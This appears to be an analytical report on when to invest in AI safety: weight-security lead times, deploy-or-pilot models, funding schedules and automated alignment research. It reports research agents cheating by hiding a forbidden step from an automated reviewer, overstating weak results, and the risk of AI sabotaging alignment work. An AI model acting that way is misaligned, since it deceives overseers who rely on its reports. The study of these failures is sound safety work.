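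The same conflict arises when a developer protects its models from theft. Suppose a security upgrade costs $10 million and lowers the chance that someone steals a model's weights in the coming year by 2.5 percentage points. New hardware has an even chance of making the upgrade useless after that year. At 5 per cent interest, waiting to find out saves $5.2 million on average. If a stolen copy does $100 million of damage and is outdated after a year, buying now prevents an expected loss of only $2.5 million, so the developer should wait. If the copy does the same damage in each of three years, buying now prevents an expected loss of about $7.1 million, so the developer should buy at once. The developer should also buy at once if the damage lasts only one year but comes to $300 million.

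### Waiting for the first breach

In Pindyck's example, knowledge about the damage arrives by itself, but in computer security a company may learn how much protection it needs only when someone breaks in. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Information Security Expenditures and Real Options*, used this to explain why firms put off part of their security spending until after a breach. Waiting may be a rational use of the option to invest later, even if it can look careless. Tatsumi and Goto (2010), in *Optimal Timing of Information Security Investment*, applied real options to the timing of security investment more generally.

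Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a company has attackers who will break in every year until it buys a $1 million safeguard. If the company waits for the first breach before buying, it has a one in ten chance of paying for both the breach and the safeguard, and otherwise pays nothing. With a breach that costs $500,000, waiting costs $150,000 on average, compared with $1 million for buying the safeguard now. Ignoring interest, waiting is cheaper on average as long as a breach costs less than $9 million.

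If the first breach costs $1 billion, the company that waits accepts an average loss of about $100 million to save at most $900,000. A breach that destroys the company or kills many people is worse still, because anything learned from it comes too late for those it harms. A wait-and-see approach depends on being able to survive the first accident and learn from it.

A year without an accident also reveals little about the risk. Suppose a developer gives equal odds to two hazard rates for a catastrophe, 0.05 and 0.01 a year. After one quiet year, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50 to 49 per cent. After ten quiet years it is still 40 per cent, and if the higher rate was the true one, the chance of a catastrophe within those ten years was 39 per cent. By Bernanke's reasoning, a wait that reveals so little has almost no option value. The developer needs a safer source of information,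 such as tests or the limited pilot that firms in Tewari's model can choose instead of deploying or waiting.

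## Pilots, upgradeable designs and lead times

A firm that waits for better AI misses the experience it would have gained by working with current AI, and it cannot buy that experience later. In Tewari's model, the firm can gain some of it through a pilot, a limited trial that leaves the large decision for later.

### Deploy, pilot or wait

The model has two dates, now and next year. A firm that uses AI earns a yearly surplus of A·k·m, where A is the economic importance of the task, k is the firm's own capability, and m is the quality of the AI that anyone can buy. Capability covers what the firm has to build up itself, such as usable data, ways to check results and staff who can spot a bad answer. Because k multiplies m, better AI is worth more to a firm that knows how to use it.

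Today's quality is m₀. Next year's quality M is uncertain, but its average μ is higher than m₀. Full deployment has a sunk cost I, and the firm values a dollar next year at δ dollars today.

A firm that deploys now pays I, earns this year's surplus and raises its capability by d through daily use. Next year, the upgrade capture ρ determines how much of the improvement in AI its system receives. The value of deploying is

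D = A·k·m₀ − I + δ·A·(k + d)·[m₀ + ρ·(μ − m₀)]

A firm that waits sees next year's AI first and pays I only if the surplus will exceed it. With E standing for the average over all possible values of M, waiting is worth

W = δ·E[max(A·k·M − I, 0)]

A pilot costs p and earns nothing this year, but raises capability by ℓ before the same decision:

P = −p + δ·E[max(A·(k + ℓ)·M − I, 0)]

Suppose the outlook for next year's AI improves slightly. Waiting becomes more valuable only in the cases in which the firm would go on to adopt, while deploying becomes more valuable in proportion to the upgrade capture. Faster progress therefore favours waiting over deploying when

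k·Pr(A·k·M > I) > ρ·(k + d)

where Pr is the probability that adoption will pay next year. The more a firm learns from daily use, the less often this condition holds.

A pilot beats waiting when it costs less than it adds to the value of next year's decision, which means that p is below

p* = δ·E[max(A·(k + ℓ)·M − I, 0) − max(A·k·M − I, 0)]

If a pilot produces a polished demonstration but the firm learns nothing from it that it can use with the next model, the pilot's ℓ is close to zero, so almost any price is too high.

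Deploying at once beats both alternatives when the upgrade capture is at least

ρ* = (V − D₀) / [δ·A·(k + d)·(μ − m₀)]

where V is the larger of W and P, and D₀ is the value of deploying a system with no upgrade capture. Tewari calls this the modularity threshold, because a firm raises ρ by building its system from parts it can replace separately. It might keep its data and its tests apart from the model, for instance, so that it can change supplier without starting again.

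### A worked case

In Tewari's example, A = 1, k = 0.8, m₀ = 1, I = 2 and δ = 0.95. The amount learned from deployment is d = 0.2, and the amount learned from a pilot, which costs p = 0.12, is ℓ = 0.4. Next year's quality averages 1.8, but most outcomes are below that and a few are far above it.

Without a pilot, adoption next year is profitable only if quality exceeds 2.5, which has a probability of about 5 per cent. A pilot lowers this threshold to 1.67, and the probability of exceeding it is 57 per cent. Waiting is therefore worth 0.014 and the pilot 0.117. The pilot remains better than waiting as long as it costs less than about 0.22.

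The value of deploying now is −0.25 + 0.76ρ, where ρ is the upgrade capture. If ρ is 0.2, the firm would lose 0.098 by deploying now, so it should run the pilot. If ρ is 0.8, it would gain 0.358 and should deploy at once. Deploying now becomes the better choice when ρ exceeds 0.48.

The table shows how the choice changes with the outlook. The last column applies Tewari's formula to the published values.

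| Average quality next year | Value of waiting | Value of a pilot | Upgrade capture needed to deploy now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.000 | −0.103 | 0.66 |
| 1.8 | 0.014 | 0.117 | 0.48 |
| 2.4 | 0.160 | 0.726 | 0.73 |

A somewhat better outlook lowers the threshold, because an upgradeable system has more improvement to capture. A much better outlook raises it again, because the firm can also get that improvement through a pilot, without committing to today's design. In this example, fast progress is mainly a reason to run a pilot. At an average of 1.8, a slight improvement in the outlook favours a pilot over deploying if the upgrade capture is below 0.69, but favours waiting over deploying only if it is below 0.04.

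Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that specialises in AI and business software, and discloses that the firm may hold investments the subject affects. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates. The model assumes that upgradeable design is free and that the firm adopting AI knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot. It accounts for competition only through a fixed cost of delay, which a firm can subtract from the value of waiting and piloting. If that cost were 0.1, the threshold in the example would fall from 0.48 to 0.35. A fixed cost cannot represent how rivals react to one another's dates.

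### What firms have done

Gandhi and colleagues found that firms more exposed to generative AI cut investment after late 2022, which fits the idea that firms wait under uncertainty. But borrowing also became more expensive for exposed firms. *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied the bonds of US non-financial companies from 2021 to 2024, two years on either side of ChatGPT's release. It compared firms by how exposed their workers were to generative AI and measured the credit spread, the extra interest a company pays compared with the US government.

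After ChatGPT's release, spreads were nearly 0.08 percentage points wider for each standard deviation of exposure. For the high-exposure firms, with $1.74 trillion of bonds outstanding, this implies about $1.39 billion a year in extra interest. The effect disappeared when the team reran the analysis with a release date one year earlier, and it was larger than the effects they found when they randomly shuffled the exposure scores among firms 1,000 times.

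The extra interest on a $100 million loan would be about $80,000 a year, which seems too little to stop many projects, so higher borrowing costs are a weak alternative to the waiting explanation. A stronger alternative is that exposed firms expected to lose some customers to AI, or planned to operate with fewer workers and less equipment. They would then have invested less without planning to make up the difference later. Share prices of exposed firms rose, which suggests that investors did not expect most of them to shrink, but firms can earn higher profits with fewer workers and offices. If the firms were waiting, their investment should recover as the uncertainty fades.

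Business surveys show wide use of AI but limited results. McKinsey found in November 2025 that 39 per cent of companies saw a positive effect on operating profit, according to Harvard's Belfer Center (2026). Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Storm, in a polemical working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, writes that about 80 per cent of them reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity over three years. Tewari, citing the same survey and work by Bonney and colleagues, reports that adoption varies greatly with a firm's size, industry and management. The firms in all these surveys were describing their experience with older models than those now on sale.

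A much-quoted 2025 study from MIT reported no return in 95 per cent of cases. The Belfer Center describes these cases as companies that had invested in generative AI, while Storm describes them as pilots. The difference matters because a pilot in Tewari's model earns nothing in its first year even when it is the best choice. A useful pilot and a useless one would look the same in that year's accounts, and could be told apart only by the firm's later decisions.

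### When building takes years

In the cases so far, a firm could act as soon as it decided to. But many safety measures have a lead time, a delay between the decision to build them and the day they work. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1987) studies projects that a firm can build only at a limited speed and that earn nothing until they are complete. The firm can halt construction when the outlook worsens and resume it later, so each stage of spending buys the right to continue, and uncertainty is again a reason to be cautious about investing.

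Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996), in *Investment Lags*, showed that a long lead time can reverse the usual tendency of uncertainty to delay investment. A firm that waits for good news before it starts building will miss good market conditions during construction. If it can abandon the project cheaply when the news is bad, greater uncertainty may lead it to start sooner.

Suppose foreign states will want to steal a developer's models from the third year to the thirteenth. A secure facility takes three years to build. Design and site work take the first year and cost $10 million, and the rest costs $90 million. By the end of the first year, the developer will know how much harm the facility would prevent each year. The example ignores interest.

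If the facility is certain to prevent $8 million of harm a year, it prevents $80 million overall and is not worth building. Now suppose it will prevent either $4 million or $12 million a year, with equal probability, and the developer will learn which after a year. The average is the same, but the developer can stop after the first year if the figure is $4 million. Starting now is worth $5 million on average. Waiting a year to learn the figure is worth $4 million, because the facility then opens a year late. If the figure will be either zero or $16 million, starting now is worth $25 million and waiting is worth $22 million.

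In this example, greater uncertainty makes a project that was not worth building worth starting at once. The example also departs from Bernanke's principle that only bad news matters, because the lost year does more harm when the high outcome is more dangerous. A developer that could build the facility in a day would lose nothing by waiting for the answer.

Waiting is even less useful when the only way to learn the answer is to do the work. Crouzet and Eberly give the example of a drug company, which finds out whether a drug works only by running trials. Uncertainty can then increase investment, because the company can abandon a drug that fails and keep one that works. Similarly, a developer has to hire security staff and test them to learn whether they can detect an intruder.

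### Lead times in AI security

Protection of model weights is the best documented case. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, defined five security levels. Level 3 protects against criminal groups and insiders, while Level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that no one could yet achieve Level 5 and that parts of it might take years. It advised organisations that will need several levels within a few years to start the slowest measures for the higher levels before they finish the lower ones. In *Security*, an undated talk from the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing Level 2 and moving to Level 3.

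The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that began work in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. A year after starting, it published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft covers only measures that developers must plan years ahead, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting. Chip makers, for example, need years to add security features, and a developer can influence a chip only while its maker is still planning it. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, says Level 5 could take five years of research and development, somewhat longer than the task force's schedule allows.

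Ordinary electrical equipment can take as long as the security technology. The table compares the typical delivery times Jhaveri gave in February 2026, in *The AI data center bill of materials*, with the task force's dates.

| Item | Lead time |
|---|---|
| AI chips and complete systems, through some suppliers | 8 to 16 weeks |
| High-voltage switchgear | 45 to 80 weeks |
| Large power transformers | 80 to 210 weeks |
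| Partial first draft of the Level 5 standard | About 1 year |
| Level 5 security, as the task force plans it | About 3 to 4 years |

A written standard then needs review, revision and adoption. The July workshop agenda from the US standards agency, NIST (2026), included the Level 5 draft, a Level 3 standard from RAND and a government framework for data-centre security. The agency invited comments on a draft of its own framework until 25 September, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. More than two years had passed since RAND defined the levels. Europe's standards for its AI Act have also come later than planned.

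Reliable figures for how long it takes to train an evaluator are harder to find than delivery times for electrical transformers. Part of an evaluator's skill is like Tewari's k in that an organisation cannot acquire it just by waiting for a better model.

AI progress can shorten some of these delays more than others. Agents can already write much of the code for a monitoring system, but they do not make a factory deliver an electrical transformer next month or make rival companies agree on a standard. If the time horizon of AI agents kept doubling every 129 days, it would grow about 360-fold during a three-year construction project. A developer that waited to start building until its models clearly needed Level 5 would therefore have much more capable models to protect by the time the building opened.

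The task force proposes doing the slow work in advance, so that a developer can switch on Level 5 within six months of deciding to. Suppose a developer would otherwise need three years, and that from the moment the need is clear the hazard rate of a theft costing $1 billion is 0.05 a year. The probability of a theft before protection is in place is 13.9 per cent over three years and 2.5 per cent over six months. The preparation therefore saves $115 million on average if the need arises. It is worth up to $57 million if the chance of that is one in two, and up to about $11 million if the chance is one in ten. A developer that bears only a fifth of the damage would pay at most a fifth of these sums.

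### Adding safety late, or building for the wrong system

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) argues for building safety in early. It cites a 1984 report on buying aircraft, written for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Later additions cost more and are sometimes impossible. The designers of many early internet protocols, for instance, gave little thought to security, and users still have security problems as a result. The 75 per cent figure is about aircraft and counts decisions, not money or accidents, so it supports considering safety at the design stage but doesn't show how much a developer saves by doing so.

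The Level 5 draft gives more specific examples. Its secure zones need shielding to stop outsiders from reading signals from the equipment, and builders should include this in the original construction as far as practicable. Systems with direct access to a model's weights must run inside isolated enclaves. A developer may have several enclaves, but each must fit within a single facility and have a physical limit on how much data can leave. Larger transfers between enclaves must use encrypted physical media. A company that trains one model across several sites might therefore have to adapt its method or stop splitting training between sites. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, wants the US government to examine which existing facilities it could convert, so retrofitting may still be feasible at some sites.

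Spending early also risks protecting a kind of AI system that developers stop building. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether anyone can secure long-distance connections between sites against a state. If no one can, the rule on physical media would have to stay, even if it made training across several locations impractical. They also leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough, and whether any filter can reliably catch data meant to corrupt a model. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed even about the goal. Some thought Level 3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

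A security design can become less effective as AI advances. The limit on outgoing data, for example, works because the weights of frontier models fill terabytes. If a line can carry at most 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to copy a one-terabyte model. If a later model with the same abilities takes up a tenth of the space, the thief needs only ten. A developer that can easily lower the limit can restore the delay, but one whose daily work has come to depend on the full 10 gigabytes would have to disrupt that work to do so.

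A simple comparison brings the two risks together. Let c be the cost of including a safety feature now, R the cost of adding it later, and q the probability that the developer will need it in its present form. Leaving aside interest and any harm in the meantime, the developer should include the feature now if

c < q·R

If shielding costs $20 million during construction and $100 million afterwards, it is worth including when the chance of needing it is above 20 per cent. Software may cost less to add later than to build now, because better AI will do the work more cheaply. In that case, there is no reason to build it early, even if it will certainly be needed. If a feature cannot be added later, the developer has to weigh the cost of including it now against the harm it would prevent, or against the cost of rebuilding if that is less. The developer therefore does best to decide feature by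 feature. It can reserve space, power and secure cable routes in a new building long before it chooses which monitoring software to run there.

### Which safety spending is a pilot

Nevo's proposal follows this order. The US government would first build small secure facilities that can run models but not train large ones. Staff would practise there, engineers would find faults in the design, and the facilities could house a model found after training to need special protection. Full-scale secure data centres, costing tens of billions of dollars, would follow. The small facilities are pilots in Tewari's sense, because most of what people learn in them would remain useful if the final design changed. They would also provide some protection from the start.

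Several cheaper kinds of safety spending also resemble a pilot. A developer can train evaluators, analyse threats, try out a monitoring system on one team's agents, or help to draft a standard that nobody yet has to follow. The value of this work depends on how much of it remains useful when the model changes. Records of how attacks unfold and a method for judging test results probably will, but tests that depend on one model's quirks probably won't, even if they cost little.

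Building a full-scale secure data centre, developing a custom chip and disconnecting a company's whole research network from the internet are full commitments. So is a binding technical standard, once firms have built their systems around it. A high upgrade capture can justify starting these early, for example if the data centre can house several generations of hardware. Ordering an electrical transformer is a partial commitment, since the buyer may be able to use it at another site or sell it.

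A firm that pilots an AI product goes without some profit for a year, but a developer that pilots monitoring on one team leaves all its other agents unmonitored. Tewari's formulas don't include the harm those agents might do. A pilot is not enough if a complete system already prevents more harm than the developer would save by waiting, as the $10 million monitor did when the whole loss counted.

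## The argument for doing safety research later, with better AI

Delaying a monitoring system for today's AI agents means going without the protection it would provide now. Research on how to align or inspect the AI systems of 2035 protects nobody until those systems exist, so a funder can postpone it without losing any protection in the meantime. By then, AI may do the research faster and more cheaply. Researchers will also be able to study the actual systems, whereas those who start now may spend years on designs that developers later abandon.

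Suppose the price of safety research halves every year and a funder's savings earn 5 per cent. After three years the funder can buy more than nine times as much research as today. Suppose also there is a 50 per cent chance that dangerous systems arrive within those three years, which would make the postponed research useless. Waiting still buys over four times as much usable research on average.

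This calculation assumes that nine times the money produces nine times the results and that all kinds of research are equally easy to postpone. Critics of waiting dispute both assumptions.

### Work that can wait and work that cannot

In July 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord asked, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, when an hour of work against threats to humanity's survival is most valuable. His main reason for delay is "nearsightedness", meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how best to deal with it. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later learn that another danger was greater, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was less than a tenth as valuable as the same research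 done later, partly because later researchers would have better tools.

Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Course setting, or finding out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction, saves more effort the sooner someone does it. Training and better organisation (Ord's "self-improvement") bring benefits for longer when they happen early. Growth compounds, so an hour of early recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has serial depth, meaning that each stage has to be complete before the next can begin. Ord was least certain about this last effect, because the business examples he knew suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

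Ord therefore recommended a decade of mostly course setting, training and growth, with more direct research on specific risks in later decades. He thought early direct research was worthwhile mainly where it served those first three aims, for example by showing whether a risk was credible or earning the field academic respect. The factors of ten are his guesses, and he called for quantitative models to test his argument. The decade he had in mind ended in 2024, so on his schedule direct research should now take a larger share.

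### How quickly a funder should spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built such a model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a person can. A single funder starts with $4 billion and decides each year how much to spend on safety research, how much to spend on influence over AI developers, and how much to save. Savings grow by 20 per cent a year at first and by 8.5 per cent in the long run. With Cook's preferred inputs, the stock of research R changes at the rate

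dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03·R

where x is yearly spending on research. Because of the exponent 0.3, doubling the spending adds only 23 per cent to the year's output. The second term removes 3 per cent of the stock each year as old work becomes irrelevant. Influence has even weaker returns to spending and fades faster, losing half its value in 2.8 years. Together, research and influence determine the probability that AGI goes well, along an S-shaped curve that is steep only in the middle. The funder chooses the spending plan that maximises this probability, averaged over the possible arrival dates of AGI.

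The table shows the share of its capital the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030, with a range where the published text gives more than one figure.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI expected 2030 | AGI expected 2040 | AGI expected 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Funders were actually spending at most 3 per cent. In the model, the case for saving is strongest when AGI is distant and safety is hard, because a small stock of research then achieves almost nothing and the funder needs a large one before additional research makes much difference.

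The exact percentages deserve little weight. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook writes that he thought about each of his estimates for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The two based their $4 billion figure on wealth that was more than half Sam Bankman-Fried's, and his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the following month. If the funder in the model has a tenth of the money, it saves more and spends later.

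The model also leaves out most of the argument for waiting, because it barely represents AI that speeds up safety research. Cook and Corlouer expected this omission to matter little. The nearest substitute is a "fire alarm", a final period in which the funder knows that AGI is close and can spend heavily. If the funder can spend 20 per cent of its money in a final year like this, its measure of success rises by 56 per cent. In the model, the alarm also makes it best to spend faster beforehand rather than save for the final year, which Cook and Corlouer had not expected.

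### What shorter timelines change

In October 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus put the median date for AGI at 2040. Forecast dates have since become much earlier. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) reproduces a graph in which the site's average forecast falls from about 50 years away to about five within a five-year period. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AGI soon, has a median of 2030. For a funder who thinks safety is of medium difficulty, moving from 2040 to 2030 raises the best spending rate in Cook and Corlouer's table from 12 to 30 per cent. Even that may be too low, because 2030 was eight years away when they built the model and is now four.

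Ord's median estimate is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. In 2014 he used a survey median of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. The definitions differ, but the expected date has hardly changed, and 12 of the 26 years between 2014 and 2040 have passed. On Ord's numbers, the case for postponing specific research is weaker than it was in 2014, mostly because much less time is left.

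Ord is far from certain of that date, and his 80 per cent interval runs from three years to a hundred. He expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us, when only blunt responses will remain, so a funder who waits to learn the date will probably learn it too late. Ord also warns against planning only for an early arrival. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce results loses only a fifth of its expected value.

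Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, calculated how much a wrong forecast harms a funder's prospects. A funder that is almost sure of a median AGI date near 2039, and then becomes convinced of one near 2027, improves its prospects by about 40 per cent by changing its plan. Correcting the opposite mistake improves them by about 20 per cent. When safety is hard, however, the most harmful mistake is to be wrongly sure that AGI is near, because the funder spends its money too early for it to have much effect. Shifts of less than ten percentage points in the funder's confidence make little difference.

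### What AI researchers could do by late 2026

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports the most direct test of AI as a safety researcher. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery of users and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score from three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

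The agents' top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on another benchmark they had not been told about. The methods chosen for wider testing kept their effect on models up to 4.7 times as large. 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven faults. The agents beat the best human proposal for all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

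The comparison favours the agents. They could try again after every score, while the researchers submitted a single idea and never saw a result. The agents' figure is also inflated by luck, because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without harming general ability, which made the human result easy to beat. Two of the three authors, Chen and Kirchner, are affiliated with Anthropic, which made the model the agents ran on. Even so, the experiment shows that current AI can cheaply improve a model's behaviour when someone has already defined and measured the fault.

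Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would answer a question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use per question, plus computing for experiments. The original authors reviewed the results as conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half the model budget unspent.

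The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample. But the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that succeeded in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, and a second run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, so the model's general ability cannot explain the difference in results. The more likely reason for the difference is that only one of the tasks supplied a score after every attempt.

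Having a score to improve is not enough when the task calls for a new idea. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one, which the models had never seen and in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2 per cent. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Prime Intellect, a company that had agents compete to speed up the training of a small model, likewise reports that no run produced a fundamentally new method, although the best models did far better than the rest.

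Newer models have come out since most of these tests, and in METR's November update the newest were already close to designing useful evaluations. A funder deciding in December 2026 can reasonably expect AI systems to be much better at research within a year or two. The case for waiting then depends on whether people will be able to tell good safety research from bad.

### Checking the work

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that safety research is harder to check than capabilities research. A team that wants a more capable model can train one, run it on a benchmark and try again. A safety team wants to know whether a model will misbehave once it has real power, but cannot safely give the model that power to find out. The team has to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on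 weaker models, and judge how much they reveal about the real case. People may make systematic errors in these judgements, and there is no known answer to check them against.

AI may make these errors harder to notice. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the mistakes that survive tend to be those that people miss. Some will be unlike any a human would make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Copies of the same model also tend to share blind spots. Suppose ten studies each have a one in ten chance of wrongly finding a model safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that a shared flaw makes every study wrong, the chance that all are wrong stays at 5 per cent or more, however many further studies the agents add.

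These arguments concern future systems, and Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often such errors get through. The 2026 experiments partly support the arguments. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, including some in which an agent hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. They caught these runs because the rules were explicit and a second program read the code. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so a team with one poor measure could easily have believed it had succeeded.

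The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, replies in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that the difficulty varies across the field. He argues that AI should begin with the safety research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. If that goes well, a very large amount of such research could help people automate the rest safely. In a comment on the paper, one reader objects that alignment research would still differ from capability research, because capability research is eventually tested against plain facts such as revenue, and a failed attempt usually wastes only time, while a failure of alignment may be permanent.

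### What a late start loses

At least one part of safety research has to be done before AI can take over the rest. Someone has to establish that the first AI researchers are not sabotaging the research, and those AIs' own assurances cannot settle the question. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents supplies evidence that the next is safe, so an error about the first can spread to all the others.

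Some critics go further and hold that AI will be either useless or unsafe for this purpose until people have made radical progress on alignment themselves. Carlsmith disagrees in *AI for AI safety*. He argues that developers will use AI to speed up capabilities work in any case, and that if safety research still depended on human labour, it would quickly fall behind unless developers also slowed down. He considers it foolish to give up the most powerful tool available before anyone has seriously tried to use it.

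Early work also trains people and helps them decide what to measure. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested could improve honesty because researchers had already built a benchmark for it. Fresh agents that began from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own starting point. These results favour using human time for definitions and tests, and leaving AI to search for a method that passes them.

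A third loss is time, because adding people does not always speed up research that must be done in stages. Cook and Corlouer's equation gives a rough estimate of this effect. A funder that spends $1 million a year for ten years produces five times as much research as one that spends $10 million in the tenth year, leaving aside interest and outdated work. The late funder would catch up only if AI made each dollar buy about 215 times as much labour. The agents in the August experiment cost about 1/38 as much per hour as people.

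This result depends heavily on the exponent. Cook's plausible range extends from 0.1 to 0.6, and at 0.6 a fivefold fall in the price of labour is enough. AI can also work faster, which helps more than working cheaply. If AI did every step of the research ten times as fast, a year would produce as much as ten years do now. But a long training run still takes months, and some faults appear only after people have used a system for a while.

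Carlsmith himself worries that the period for using AI in this way may be short. He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to transform safety research but not yet able to overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. The two abilities may arrive together, leaving no such period, or AI may progress through it too fast for anyone to use it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the sweet spot begins when AI can do tasks that take a person a month and ends when it can do tasks that take a year, a twelvefold increase. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 129 days, the period lasts about 15 months. If progress becomes twice as fast, it lasts less than eight months. A safety team that needs six months to build its tests and recruit reviewers would spend 40 per cent of the longer period, and almost 80 per cent of the shorter one, on preparation. Developers could lengthen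 the period by slowing down during it, and Carlsmith thinks a pause may achieve more then than earlier, because capable AI could use the extra time. Carlsmith writes in a later essay that the amount of time matters even if AI does all the alignment work.

Those who favour waiting can accept most of these replies. They can pay for tests, reviewers and checks on the first AI researchers now, and put off only the search for solutions to problems in systems that don't exist yet. Carlsmith himself lists premature effort among the risks of using AI for safety, since a slightly better model might have done the same work far more efficiently. But in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), safety knowledge lowers every later risk, so gaining it sooner reduces more of those risks. How much a funder should support now then depends on how well today's findings apply to new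 designs. Cook guessed that between 1 and 30 per cent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful for an AGI that arrived in 2050. The loss over four years should be much smaller.

### The same dispute about carbon emissions

Climate economists argued over a similar question in the 1990s. In a 1996 article in *Nature*, Wigley, Richels and Edmonds compared ways of keeping carbon dioxide below a chosen concentration. They found it cheaper to let emissions follow their usual course for some years and then cut them more steeply. Power stations last for decades, and closing them early wastes money. Low-carbon technology would improve in the meantime, and money set aside for the cuts would earn interest. Oceans and plants would also absorb part of the early emissions, so total emissions could be slightly higher.

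The three rejected the conclusion that governments should do nothing. They wanted to postpone most of the reduction in emissions, but later cuts would be cheap only if research on low-carbon energy continued without a break, and new long-lived equipment had to emit less from the start. People who argue for late safety research would postpone the research itself and count on the AI industry to make it cheaper.

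Michael Grubb, an energy economist, objected in 1997 that much of the fall in costs comes from building and using a technology, so clean energy may stay expensive for a long time if the world waits for it to become cheap. The same year, Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade included in the calculation that energy systems change slowly and that nobody knew how strict the final limit would have to be. If there was a substantial chance of a strict limit, starting early was better, because a late and sudden change would be very expensive.

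Both sides were partly right. The cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 85 per cent between 2010 and 2020, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency, so later cuts did become much cheaper. But the cost fell largely because early buyers, many of them subsidised, had paid for expensive panels. The limit also became stricter in 2015, when governments agreed in Paris to keep warming well below 2 degrees, and emissions kept rising. The UN Environment Programme calculated in 2019 that meeting the 2-degree goal would have required cuts of 0.7 per cent a year starting in 2010, but would require 2.7 per cent a year starting in 2020.

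A safety funder can usefully ask which costs will fall without its help. AI companies and their customers will pay to make research agents cheaper. They have much less reason to pay for a good measure of deception or for people who can find the flaw in an AI's safety argument. As with solar panels, these costs may fall only after someone has paid the high early prices.

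## How much risk an extra month removes

A funder who postpones safety research has little influence over when dangerous AI systems arrive. Developers and governments have more, because they can hold a system back while researchers make it safer. During the delay, people go without the new system's benefits and remain exposed to existing dangers. An extra month lowers the total risk only if researchers learn enough in that month to reduce the risk by more than those dangers add.

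### A single launch

Damon Binder published a small model of this choice in 2021. In it, humanity faces a constant background risk of extinction from causes such as nuclear war. Successfully launching a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, ends that risk, but a failed launch destroys humanity. Safety work makes failure less likely over time. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom summarises the result in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the best time to launch is when the proportional gain from further safety work has fallen to the level of the background risk.

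If the background hazard is μ a year and safety work reduces the launch risk at a continuous rate r, that moment comes when the launch risk is

μ/(μ + r)

If the extinction hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year, humanity should wait to launch until that risk falls to 0.9 per cent. If the launch risk is 50 per cent today, that means waiting 38 years.

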